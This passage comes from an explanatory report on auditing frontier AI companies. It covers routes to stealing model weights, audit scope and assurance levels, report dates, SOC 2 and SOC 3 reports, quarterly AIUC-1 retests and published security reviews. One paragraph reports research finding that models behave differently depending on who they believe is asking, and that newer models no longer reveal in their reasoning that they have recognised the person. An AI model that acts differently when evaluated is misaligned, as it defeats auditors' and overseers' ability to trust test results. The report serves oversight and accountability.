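RAND points out that different kinds of attack can be separate routes to the same weights, and that strong protection against hackers does not make up for weak protection against bribery. As an invented example, suppose a thief could reach model M's weights in four ways: hacking the main storage system, finding a less protected copy on a research machine, breaking into the data centre, or bribing an employee. If each route independently has a 5 percent chance of leading to a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent.

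An auditor examines the main storage system, the company fixes everything the auditor finds, and that route closes completely. The auditor's favourable conclusion is correct, but the yearly risk of theft is still

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14, or about 14 percent.

Over five years the risk is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 percent, so the clean report does not mean that the weights were safe. The company would have done better to reduce the yearly risk from each of the four routes to 1 percent. No route would be completely closed, but the total yearly risk would be just under 4 percent.

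In practice, the routes are probably not independent. If a single weakness, such as an overstretched security team, tended to open the three remaining routes in the same years, the combined risk would be below 14 percent, but still at least 5 percent. But thieves who can't get into the main storage system may try harder elsewhere. If that raised the risk from each of the other routes to 6 percent, the total would be about 17 percent, and the audit would have lowered the original risk by less than 2 percentage points.

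No auditor could put reliable numbers on these routes. What they can do is list all four and state that they examined only one.

### Four ways a correct audit can mislead

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for four mistakes that occur when people treat part of an AI company as if it represented the whole.

An AI company runs many models at once, and its best-known product may be the least risky. The company may also have research versions, previews for partners, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public gets. An auditor could correctly find that the company controls its main product well, yet never see the riskier model that its own engineers use.

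The product the auditor tested may not be the one customers get. The same weights can behave differently after the company loosens a filter, changes the model's standing instructions, or gives it a new tool such as a web browser. An auditor who tests the model without a browser learns little about what it will do with one. The auditor therefore has to record the exact configuration tested and check that it matches the one in use.

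Testing only the model could understate or overstate the company's risk. A model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may still contribute to harm when other software has it carry out a long series of actions, even if both are safe on their own. But strong controls around a worrying model may keep the risk low.

The remaining mistake, which matters most for theft, is to assume that a company with a secure public service is secure elsewhere. A company may protect that service well, with logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but leave its weight storage or research code exposed. Customers could easily make this mistake because they see only the public service. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

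### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit can rule out. Higher levels involve more evidence and extend the scope from one system towards the whole company. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access also lets the auditor examine some of the model's internals, and white-box access lets them examine all of them.

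| Level | Duration | Typical access | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, some internal documents, key staff | Achievable, with early pilots already done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, safety and computing records, staff from several departments | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
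| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, weights and hardware, inspections at short notice | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it and may not notice that staff ignore a written policy. An AAL-2 auditor can discover this in the areas they sample, but could miss a training run that the company has hidden. AAL-3 should expose most concealment, and AAL-4 is for readers who think the company would use every opportunity to cheat. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They acknowledge that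 AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

AAL-1 offers little assurance about theft, because an auditor could finish the work without looking at a single access log.

### PwC's assessments of Facebook

Facebook's privacy assessments show how a company can pass an outside examination during the kind of serious failure that readers expect such an examination to catch. In 2012 the FTC finalised a settlement that required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an independent assessor review it every two years. Facebook hired the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to do the assessments.

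PwC (2013) concluded in its first report, which covered the 180 days to 11 February 2013, that Facebook's controls were effective enough "to provide reasonable assurance to protect the privacy of covered information". PwC (2017) reached the same conclusion about the two years to 11 February 2017.

In late 2015, during that second period, Facebook found out that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data from an app developer, who had collected it through Facebook. When the scandal became public in 2018, MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 data audit said Facebook’s practices were A-OK* reported that it was not known whether Facebook had told PwC.

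PwC judged Facebook by criteria that Facebook's own management wrote. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) described them as nine assertions supported by 61 controls. Facebook said it used the accountancy profession's existing, detailed privacy principles as a benchmark, but Gray found little resemblance between those principles and Facebook's list. Gray warns that such assessments can become circular, with management asserting that its programme is reasonable and the assessor certifying it on the basis of that assertion.

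PwC's staff asked questions, observed how people worked and inspected evidence. But if a company's list of controls doesn't address an important risk, an assessor can test every control on the list and still miss that risk. Mapping where users' data goes is usually a central part of a privacy audit, but Gray found no sign in the redacted reports that anyone had done it. Such a map might have led PwC to ask what app developers did with the data they received.

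Facebook shared user data with device makers, who had to make certain assurances before they got access. In its first report, PwC noted that Facebook had given it little evidence of checking those assurances, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. PwC's overall opinion was still favourable, as it was in the next two reports.

It was also unclear which companies the assessments covered. PwC left out companies that Facebook had bought but allowed to operate independently, except where they used Facebook's controls. The FTC, which had ordered the reports, had to write to Facebook in 2015 and again in 2017 to ask how the assessments had dealt with acquisitions. Members of the public got only redacted copies, so they were even less likely to be able to tell.

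In 2019, a new FTC settlement with Facebook changed what counted as evidence by requiring the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, without relying primarily on management's assertions. The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment under these rules and reported gaps and weaknesses. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* quotes its conclusion that "substantial" shortfalls remained.

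The new rules may not fully explain the different result, because Protiviti examined a later period and a new programme that Facebook was still building. Meta, as Facebook is now called, maintains in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) that it was in compliance with the order after this assessment. Even so, the company had passed three assessments in which the assessor could rely on management's assertions, and Protiviti, which could not rely on them, found substantial problems.

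### Are whole-company audits too costly or intrusive?

Companies can reasonably object that auditing everything would cost too much. When the FTC began ordering privacy assessments, one of its officials predicted that each might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Gray. By 2023 Meta was reporting more than 200,000 audit hours on a single assessment, about two years of full-time work for 50 people. At a hypothetical $200 an hour, that would come to $40 million. Meta published the hours during a dispute with the FTC, so it had a reason to emphasise the effort, but even a quarter of that time would be expensive.

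Brundage and colleagues give much lower estimates for AI companies, though they stress how uncertain these are. They expect an AAL-1 audit to cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. Meta's experience suggests the estimates for the upper levels may be too low. If an AI company paid $5 million a year for two years and its auditors worked as many hours as Meta's, the auditors would earn only $50 an hour. However, auditing an AI company should take fewer hours, because it has far less to examine than Meta, which was reviewing about 1,200 products and features a month.

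The leading developers could probably afford even a costly audit. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. For a small developer, $1 million could be prohibitive.

Paying for a broader audit doesn't always help. Google's first privacy assessment covered everything from search to driverless cars in 22 pages, and Gray considered its seven points so vague or repetitive that they were meaningless. Gray would prefer separate assessments for different product lines. That can fit with the whole-company approach, because Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit may concentrate on one area if the auditor relates the conclusions to the company as a whole. For weight security, an auditor could list every copy and every route to it, test the most dangerous routes in depth, and name the ones left untested.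 The list would cost much less than testing everything, and readers would have learned from it about the three open routes to model M.

The objection about intrusion is harder to answer, since every auditor with deep access is another person who could leak or steal something. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the company limited access to a few dozen people at most. But an auditor doesn't need to read the weights to find out who can copy them. The auditor could learn much of this from access lists, logs and a permitted attempt to transfer a dummy file.

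Auditors who need to see secrets can work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and the company can divide sensitive material among them so that no auditor sees all of it. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already make similar arrangements when they examine each other's secrets before a merger. Software that lets an outsider test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets is less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

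A company may have good reasons to refuse an auditor's request. If it gives no adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as auditors in other fields do, and count the refusal against the company.

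## Dates: the period tested and how long the conclusion lasts

Even an audit with a good scope can mislead readers who don't know when the auditor tested the system or which version the auditor tested. A company's announcement may give only the date of the report, which makes the evidence look newer than it is.

### The dates a report should carry

Suppose an auditor examines the earlier claim that, from January to June 2027, nobody acting alone could move a copy of model M's weights out of storage. The auditor finds an administrator's account that could bypass the rule requiring two approvals, and the company removes the bypass during the audit. The report should then give these details (the dates are invented).

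| Detail | In this example | What a reader loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation period | 1 January to 30 June 2027 | Which events and records the conclusion covers |
| When the auditor gathered evidence | 5 July to 20 August 2027 | Which tests bear on the past and which only on the day of the test |
| Versions tested | Model M, version 2.1, and the storage system's settings on 12 July | Whether the company still uses what the auditor tested |
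| Report date | 15 September 2027 | How far the auditor took later events into account |
| Expiry date | 30 June 2028, or sooner if a stated condition fails | When to stop relying on the conclusion |
| Retest of each fix | Company removed the bypass on 5 August; auditor retested on 18 August | Whether any outsider checked the repair |

The first two rows differ because only some evidence covers the period before the auditor collected it. A log that the auditor reads in July can show what happened in March. But if the auditor attempts a forbidden transfer in July and the system blocks it, that shows only that the control worked in July. To apply the result to March, the auditor also needs records showing that nobody changed the control in between.

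The newest records behind the report's main conclusion are from June, so a customer who reads it in December 2027 is relying on evidence more than five months old, though the report's September date might make it seem three months old. Under the IAASB's standard, the auditor must consider relevant events up to the date of the report, so a theft discovered in August should affect it. That doesn't mean the auditor kept testing the controls until September.

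If the company says it has fixed the bypass, that claim is a self-assessment until the auditor repeats the test. A successful retest on 18 August shows that the fix worked that day. It doesn't change the finding about January to June, and the next audit will have to establish whether the fix lasted.

The expiry date marks how long readers can reasonably treat the conclusion as evidence about the present. What was true of the six months tested stays true after that date. Even a recent audit is no guarantee, though. Auditors certified a factory in Karachi weeks before the 2012 fire that killed more than 250 people there.

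### SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2

In a SOC 2 Type 1 report, an auditor assesses whether the company's controls are suitably designed as of a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also assesses whether those controls operated effectively over a period, according to the business and legal site Mondaq.

For a Type 1 report on model M, the accountant might read the approval rule on 30 June, see that it is switched on, and judge that it would stop an employee acting alone. The company could pass even if it had switched the rule on that morning. A Type 1 report is still useful to a company whose controls are too new to have a history to test.

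For a Type 2 report, the accountant might pick 40 transfers at random from six months of logs and ask to see both approvals for each. This is much better evidence, but it can miss occasional failures. If 2 percent of all transfers lacked an approval, a random sample of 40 would have about a 45 percent chance (0.98⁴⁰) of including none of them. If the company records approvals electronically, the accountant may be able to use software to check every transfer instead.

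Companies commonly choose a test period of three to twelve months. A control that operates once a year, such as a review of who has access, may not operate at all during a three-month period. Comparing the dates of successive reports can also reveal gaps. If one report covers January to June 2027 and the next covers January to June 2028, nobody has tested the six months between them.

Companies often cover the time since their last report with a gap letter, or bridge letter, in which management tells customers that, to its knowledge, the controls have not materially changed since the observation period ended. These letters usually cover a few months. The accountant has not tested those months and doesn't sign the letter, so it is a self-assessment, even when the company sends it with the audit report. A letter that lists specific changes is still better than no letter, because the company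 can be caught leaving one out.

The tested period can end long before a customer relies on the report. In April 2026 the anonymous wiki stateofai.pages.dev (2026) listed OpenAI's SOC 2 report as covering January to June 2025. If the entry was up to date, a customer relying on the report that April had no audited evidence about the previous nine months. OpenAI may have had a newer report that the wiki missed, so the listing is more useful as an illustration than as evidence about OpenAI.

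### Card companies between yearly assessments

Payment-card security provides some of the few figures on how well companies keep up their controls between assessments. Organisations that handle card payments must follow the 12 main requirements of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The telecommunications company Verizon also assesses compliance with the standard, and for years it published how many organisations passed an interim assessment, held between the yearly ones.

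In the 2015 edition of Verizon's report, 20 percent passed, up from 11.1 percent the year before, according to Digital Transactions. Verizon (2017) reported that the pass rate rose to 48.4 percent in 2015 and 55.4 percent in 2016. But it was down to 52.5 percent in the 2018 edition, as the PCI Security Standards Council (2018), which writes the standard, acknowledged. Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020) reported that only 27.9 percent maintained full compliance in 2019, the third yearly fall in a row according to Security Management's *Payment Problems*.

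These figures are old, and they come from organisations that Verizon itself assessed, as Inside Privacy pointed out about an earlier edition. Verizon also sells help with compliance, so bad results help its business. An organisation fails if it lacks a single required control, and some of those that failed may never have met the whole standard. The figures make it hard to assume that a company that passed its last assessment still has every control in place, but they don't show that 72 percent of card companies became insecure within a year of passing.

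It is less clear how much the lapses mattered. Verizon investigated nearly 300 payment-card breaches between 2010 and 2016, and its *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) reported that none of the organisations fully complied at the time. Low compliance among organisations in general can't explain that. If only a tenth of organisations had complied, and compliance had made no difference to the risk, about 30 of the 300 victims should have been compliant. Part of the reason is probably that the controls prevent some breaches, and part is probably that investigators who already know a thief got in look harder for a missing control and usually find one.

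The card industry's experience is a reason to prefer Type 2 reports to Type 1, and to want some checks to happen on dates the company can't prepare for. The percentages themselves shouldn't be applied to AI companies, which are unlike retailers and hotels.

### How quickly an AI system outgrows its audit

Controls can lapse through neglect even when the system they protect stays the same. AI companies also keep changing their systems. A new model version, a looser filter or a new storage location could make an earlier audit's conclusion wrong.

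A simple model shows how fast this can happen. Call a change material if it could affect the auditor's conclusion, and suppose that material changes arrive at random at an average rate λ. Divide a time t into n short intervals, each with a λt/n chance of containing a change. The chance that none of them contains one is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, and as the intervals get shorter, this approaches

e^(−λt), where e ≈ 2.718.

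| Average rate of material changes | No change after 1 month | After 3 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 92% | 78% | 37% |
| One a quarter | 72% | 37% | 2% |
| One a month | 37% | 5% | Less than 0.001% |

If a system undergoes one material change a month on average, the chance that it is still materially the same after three months is only about 5 percent. Those three months are counted from the date the auditor's evidence ends, so if the report takes ten weeks to write, most of them have passed before anyone reads it.

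The formula assumes that the average rate stays constant and that one change doesn't make another more or less likely, but companies plan their releases. If a company makes 12 changes a year but ships them in four batches of three, and the batches arrive at random, the chance of no change within three months rises to 37 percent. If it ships one change on the first of every month, the chance is zero.

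Not every material change overturns the conclusion, either. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that each one has an independent 10 percent chance of doing so. The conclusion then still holds after time t with probability e^(−0.1λt). At one change a month, that is 74 percent after three months and 30 percent after a year. A reader outside the company can't tell which changes overturn the conclusion, so even a conclusion that is probably still right needs checking.

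An audit's conclusion can become outdated even if the system doesn't change, because attackers may discover a flaw in software that the company hasn't touched for years.

The auditor's methods can go out of date too. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to (Krywko, 2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer employees of AI labs more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models' reasoning no longer shows this. An auditor who repeats last year's test on this year's model may therefore learn less from it, even if the score is the same.

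### Reviews after releases and incidents

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company about as often as it changes. Auditors would examine the parts that change slowly, such as governance and general security, once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews. Software would continuously monitor the parts that change fastest, such as system settings.

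Triggered reviews put the auditor's effort where the risk has changed, but full ones would take too long and be expensive. According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), one assessment of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, takes four to eight weeks for most organisations, including the time to fix gaps. A company that released something every month would often have to start the next assessment before it had finished the last. At the prices Brundage and colleagues expect, twelve audits a year would cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million even at AAL-1, the lowest level.

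A triggered review therefore has to be narrower than the original audit. If the company moves model M's weights to a new storage system, the auditor could retest the approval rule there without retesting the staff vetting. If the company decides which controls a change might affect, it can keep the auditor away from any it doesn't want tested. Giving the auditor the full list of changes would make this harder. Incidents are a less dependable trigger than releases, because the company has to notice an incident and then admit to it.

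### Continuous monitoring

For model M, monitoring software could check every few minutes that the approval rule is still on and alert the auditor if somebody turns it off. This would have caught the three weeks of missing logs in April from the earlier example in time to ask why.

The auditor then needs a permanent connection to the company's systems, which an attacker might exploit, and enough staff to investigate the alerts. A dishonest company could also feed the software false data. Sending the auditor only the settings and a tamper-evident log, never the weights, would reduce the risk from an attacker but not the risk of false data.

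Experts disagree about how much monitoring can reveal about a model's behaviour. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's work without the model detecting that they are looking. Steinhardt replied that sampling doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both points seem right. Monitoring can show that a model has started to misbehave in ordinary use, but someone still has to test it for things it has not yet had the chance to do.

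### When a conclusion should lapse

An auditor can also say in advance what would make the conclusion stop applying. Brundage and colleagues want each certification to specify the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company offers the model to users. If a condition no longer held, the certification would automatically be flagged or downgraded until the auditor had reviewed the change.

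For the claim about model M, the conditions might be these:

- The company keeps complete copies of the weights only in the storage systems listed in the report.
- Every transfer still needs two approvals from outside the requester's team.
- No account can bypass the rule.
- The company has not found or suspected any theft of weights.

A lapse would mean that the audit no longer supported the claim that the weights were safe, not that they were unsafe. If readers treated every lapse as a failure, companies would have a strong reason to hide changes.

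Other industries have similar rules. Brundage and colleagues note that an aviation organisation must apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, reports that the product-safety firm UL issues certificates for three years, visits every year, and can suspend a certificate without notice if the product changes.

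It is hard to decide how large a change to the system should end the audit's conclusion. If any software update ends it, the conclusion will lapse every week and customers will start to ignore it. If only a new model does, a company could remove half the safeguards from the old one and keep its certificate. Accountants have working thresholds for how large an error must be to matter, but according to Brundage and colleagues, nobody has yet agreed on an equivalent for changes to AI systems. Auditors can avoid part of this problem by writing conditions about specific controls, as in the list above, because it is fairly easy to tell whether each condition still holds. That works less well for a model's behaviour, which may shift gradually over many small updates.

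A fixed expiry date is cruder than expiry triggered by a reported change, but it takes almost no effort and works even if the company never reports one. It makes sense to have both.

### Quarterly retests under AIUC-1

The clearest example of scheduled retesting in AI is AIUC-1, a standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also insures agents, launched it in 2025. According to Schellman (2026), the first firm authorised to audit against the standard, AIUC tests an agent against thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents and repeats the tests every quarter. Schellman collects the audit evidence, and AIUC issues the certificate. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists requirements in the standard for outside tests "at least every three months", including tests for harmful answers and for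 answers outside the agent's intended job.

The decay formula gives a rough estimate of how much the extra tests help. If the agent undergoes one material change a month on average and AIUC tests it once a year, there is about an 8 percent chance that on a randomly chosen day it has not materially changed since its last test. The chance rises to about 32 percent with quarterly tests and 63 percent with monthly tests. Quarterly testing is therefore a big improvement over annual testing, but on most days customers would still be using an agent that differs materially from the one AIUC last tested.

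In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to request evidence from the latest quarterly retest. Buyers should also find out which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered. If a seller replaces the model behind an agent the day after a retest, the new model could go almost three months without a retest.

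In *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, Bramwell (19 October 2026) reported that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which sets the SOC 2 criteria, had partnered with AIUC. The two bodies will pair SOC 2 examinations with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly retests. The offering is still in a pilot phase. According to the institute's Journal of Accountancy, a full launch is expected in early 2027. Desai, whose firm sells both kinds of work, calls the pairing a promising step.

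Pairing SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense because a company's controls usually change more slowly than its agents do. However, readers will have to keep track of two sets of dates, since a SOC 2 period that ended in June doesn't cover an agent test in September. Neither standard necessarily covers the theft of model weights. AIUC-1 assesses a particular agent in use, so an agent could pass every quarter even if the developer of the underlying model protected its weights badly.

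### Before release, after release, and models that stay inside

An audit before release lets the company fix a problem, or delay the model, before customers are exposed to it. But the company may still be adjusting the model and its filters, so the auditor may not test the final version. There is also pressure to finish by the launch date. After release, the auditor can examine the system customers use and records of how they use it, but some harm may already have happened. If the company lets people download the weights, it can't take them back.

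The best compromise is probably to do most of the testing of the model's behaviour before release, then check soon afterwards that the released version matches the tested one. The signatories of the White House accord have no deadline for an audit report, so a new model could easily come out before the first audit is finished.

The release date matters much less for theft. During training, a company regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, and a thief could take one months before the public hears of the model. An observation period that begins at release leaves out those months. For model M, the period should begin when the company saves the first copy worth stealing.

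A company may also use a model only for its own research or programming and never release it. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover such models because they can cause harm without reaching a customer. A company that promises an audit "before every release" can use one of these models unaudited for years without breaking its promise. Better times to require an audit would be when training ends, when staff first use the model, and when the model gets any new permission, especially one that lets it change the company's code or reach the systems that store model weights.

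## Findings: what the report must say and who may read it

Most people who hear about an audit see only its conclusion, which may be a single sentence. A reader who also has the findings can question that conclusion.

### The parts of a finding

Government auditors in the United States build a finding from criteria, condition, cause and effect. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a training text, defines the condition as the situation that exists and the effect as its actual or potential consequences. To judge whether the problem is still there, readers also need the evidence, the severity, the company's response, the person responsible for the fix, the due date and the result of a retest.

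Written up in full, the earlier invented finding about the administrator's account that could bypass model M's approval rule might look like this.

| Part | Finding 4: one account could copy model M's weights without approval |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Two people outside the requester's team must approve every transfer of the weights. |
| What the auditor observed | From 1 January to 30 June 2027, an administrator account shared by three engineers could copy the complete weights without approval. |
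| Evidence | On 12 July the auditor used the account to move a dummy file out of storage, and the system asked for no approval. The settings history shows that the account had this power for the whole period. The logs show no transfer of weights through it, but three weeks of logs from April are missing. |
| Cause | The company created the account during an emergency in November 2026 and had no rule for closing emergency accounts. |
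| Consequence | Any of the three engineers, or a thief with the account's password, could have taken the weights alone. |
| Severity | High impact. Low difficulty for the three engineers, moderate for anyone else. |
| Company response | The company accepts the finding but thinks the severity is too high, because it had vetted all three engineers. |
| Responsible for the fix | Head of infrastructure security |
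| Due date | 6 August 2027 for this account, 30 September 2027 for a search for similar ones |
| Retest | The company removed the bypass on 5 August. On 18 August the auditor repeated the transfer, and the system blocked it. The search for similar accounts is unfinished. |

A press release might turn this into one sentence:

> We welcome the completion of an independent audit of our security and have already acted on its recommendations.

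The company could defend all of that statement, but its customers would not learn that three people could each have taken the weights, that nobody can rule out a theft in April, or that other accounts of the same kind may still exist.

The cause matters because it determines how much the company has to fix. If somebody had set up this one account by mistake, closing it might be enough, but a company with no rule for closing emergency accounts probably has more of them. GAO's *Conducting the Engagement*, part of the US government's auditing standards, also separates flaws in a control's design from flaws in its operation. The bypass is a design flaw because the account would get around the approval rule even if staff followed it perfectly. If staff had forgotten an approval on two transfers, the flaw would be in operation, and better training might fix it.

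The report should include the company's response even if the auditor disagrees with it. When the GAO makes a recommendation to a federal agency, the agency's head must state in writing what the agency has done or plans to do about it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies*. An AI company has no such duty in a voluntary audit, so the contract would have to create one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record the company's objections and, where appropriate, include them in the report so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them. A public version can identify the person responsible by job title alone, since a name could make that person a target for bribery or threats.

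### Clean, qualified, adverse, or no conclusion

Under the IAASB's standard, the auditor can turn the findings into one of four kinds of conclusion.

| Conclusion | When the auditor gives it | Example for model M |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The evidence supports the claim in all material respects. | Every transfer had two approvals and no account could bypass the rule. |
| Qualified | The claim holds except for a material problem, or a material gap in the evidence, that affects only part of it. | The auditor found no failures, but three weeks of logs are missing. |
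| Adverse | Material problems make the claim as a whole wrong. | One account could bypass the rule for the whole period. |
| None possible (a disclaimer) | The auditor could not get enough evidence, and the gap could affect the whole claim. | The company kept no transfer logs. |

Finding 4 calls for an adverse conclusion, because the claim was that nobody *could* move the weights alone. If the company had instead claimed to meet 40 requirements for weight security and failed only this one, the auditor might have given a qualified conclusion, although the weights would have been just as exposed. A company can soften its result by bundling a claim that fails with many that hold, so readers need to see the claim and the finding as well as the auditor's conclusion.

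An auditor may reach a clean conclusion despite finding flaws, if they are too minor to change it. GAO tells auditors to assess such flaws together as well as individually. A shared password, an unwatched door and a log that staff can edit might each look minor, but together they could let an employee take the model's weights without leaving a trace.

### The restricted SOC 2 report and the public SOC 3 report

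A Type 2 SOC 2 report contains the company's description of its system, a written assertion by management, the accountant's opinion, and the accountant's tests with their results, according to *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). A customer could therefore learn that 2 of the 40 transfers the accountant checked had only one approval, even if the opinion was clean.

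The report is restricted to readers such as the company's managers, current and prospective customers, business partners and regulators, provided that they know enough about the system to understand it. Schellman points out that some of them may first have to sign a nondisclosure agreement. These restrictions protect against misunderstanding and leaks, but they usually exclude journalists, independent researchers and members of the public whom a theft could harm.

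A company can share a SOC 3 report with anyone, and the report covers the same five categories as SOC 2 in less detail, according to *SOC 3®*, a page from AICPA & CIMA, the accountants' institute behind both reports. A SOC 3 report includes the auditor's opinion and management's assertion but leaves out the detailed tables of tests, according to *SOC 3 Reports*, a page from the accounting firm PBMares. The two transfers with a missing approval would therefore not appear in it. Companies typically get both reports from a single examination, so a SOC 3 report can be based on the same work as a SOC 2 report.

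A SOC 3 report is still much better than a press release, because it gives an accountant's opinion. The institute also offers an examination called SOC for Cybersecurity, which produces a report that anyone may read. It normally covers a company's whole security programme, including controls that suppliers run, though the company and the accountant may agree to narrow it to a single system or unit. An AI company that wanted to reassure the public could commission one, but the report, like a SOC 3 report, doesn't include the tests and their results.

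### Two published reviews of one AI system

Meta's Private Processing is meant to let an AI model summarise people's WhatsApp messages without Meta being able to read them. The model runs in a sealed-off part of a server, called a trusted execution environment. Before a phone sends any messages, it checks a signed statement from the server's processor about what software is running there. Meta hired two security firms, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, to look for flaws before the launch, and their reports came out in August 2025. Both reports give detailed findings, but neither ends in a formal opinion like an accountant's.

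*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 findings from 12 engineer-weeks of work by Trail of Bits. One, rated High, was that the system loaded a configuration file that the signed statement didn't cover. A Meta engineer could have added a line to the file to make the system run their own code, then read users' messages, and the phone's check would still have succeeded. Meta changed the system to accept only a fixed list of settings with short, plain values, and Hess and colleagues marked the finding as resolved. The report describes the fix, so other engineers can judge whether it is adequate.

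NCC Group's *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reported 21 findings after 115 person-days, none rated above Medium. Trail of Bits had rated eight findings High. The two teams barely disagreed about the facts, though someone comparing the totals might conclude that NCC Group thought the system much safer.

Trail of Bits (Hess and colleagues) and NCC Group (Bakos Lang and colleagues) both found, for example, that the phone accepted the processor's own account of which security patches it had, without checking this against the manufacturer's certificate. Both thought an attack would do great damage and be difficult to carry out, but Trail of Bits rated the flaw High and NCC Group rated it Low. Trail of Bits scored severity and difficulty separately, whereas NCC Group combined them into one overall risk. Another flaw let outdated software remain acceptable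 indefinitely. NCC Group rated this one higher, as Medium, while Trail of Bits rated it Informational.

Trail of Bits' marketing page *Every part of the report does a job* argues that a single severity score hides the difference between what could happen and how hard it would be to cause. The WhatsApp ratings support this. A report that gives a combined score should at least show the scores behind it.

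Each team also found serious problems that the other did not report. heise online's *Writing Help* lists unnecessary network connections that only NCC Group found, while only Trail of Bits found the configuration flaw and the lack of checks on the graphics processors that run the AI model. If Meta had hired only one firm, readers of its report would not have learned about some of these problems.

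Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 Trail of Bits findings, partly resolved four and left eight open. The eight open findings were all rated Low or Informational. Trail of Bits' blog post *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) opens by saying that several flaws had compromised the privacy model and that Meta patched them all. The post gives the full count further down, but only the audit report shows that two of the four partly resolved findings were rated High.

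One finding was that the phone could not check whether a processor belonged to Meta, so an attacker might have impersonated the system with secret keys taken from a processor elsewhere. Meta started publishing a list of its authorised machines and considered this sufficient. Hess and colleagues thought it still fell short of full assurance. The report prints both positions, so readers can weigh them.

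Neither review examined the outside companies that relay the messages and keep the public software records. Both covered code that Meta was still developing, and both said so. Trail of Bits published its report at Meta's request, and says on its marketing page that clients choose whether to publish. Its published reports may therefore give too favourable a picture of its clients, if those with embarrassing results are less likely to agree to publication.

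### What a pass is worth when companies choose what to publish

A numerical example shows how much this kind of choice can matter. Suppose that half of all AI companies are secure, and that an audit passes a secure company 95 percent of the time and an insecure one 30 percent of the time. Each company has one audit and must publish the result. Out of 100 secure and 100 insecure companies, 95 secure ones and 30 insecure ones pass, so the chance that a company with a pass is secure is

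95 / (95 + 30) = 76 percent.

Now suppose that a company may try up to three times and publish only a pass. A secure company almost always gets one. An insecure company fails all three audits with a probability of 0.7³, or about 34 percent, so it gets a pass about 66 percent of the time. The chance that a company with a published pass is secure falls to

100 / (100 + 66) ≈ 60 percent.

Without an audit, a reader would put the chance that a company is secure at 50 percent. A pass raises that to 76 percent if every company has to publish its result, but only to 60 percent if companies can hide their failures.

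Readers would be much better off if they knew how many attempts a company had made.

| Passed on | Secure companies, out of 100 | Insecure companies, out of 100 | Chance that the company is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 95 | 30 | 76% |
| Second attempt | 4.75 | 21 | 18% |
| Third attempt | 0.24 | 14.7 | 1.6% |

In this example, a company that passes on its third attempt is almost certainly insecure, but its certificate may look the same as any other company's.

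The example assumes that the company changes nothing between attempts and that each result is independent. If the company fixes its flaws after a failure, it may deserve the later pass, and it can show this by publishing the failed findings with their retests. If every auditor would notice the same flaw, trying again doesn't help, and a pass is still worth 76 percent. The independence assumption is more realistic when a company hires a different auditor each time or changes the scope until it gets a clean result.

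Companies could make failures harder to hide by announcing each audit when it begins, with the auditor's name, the scope and the expected date of the report. Outsiders would then notice if a report never appeared. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that auditors record the questions, measures and standards for success of each test before they know the results. A company could still hold an unannounced rehearsal first, but that does little harm if it leads the company to fix the problems it finds.

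### When silence is bad news

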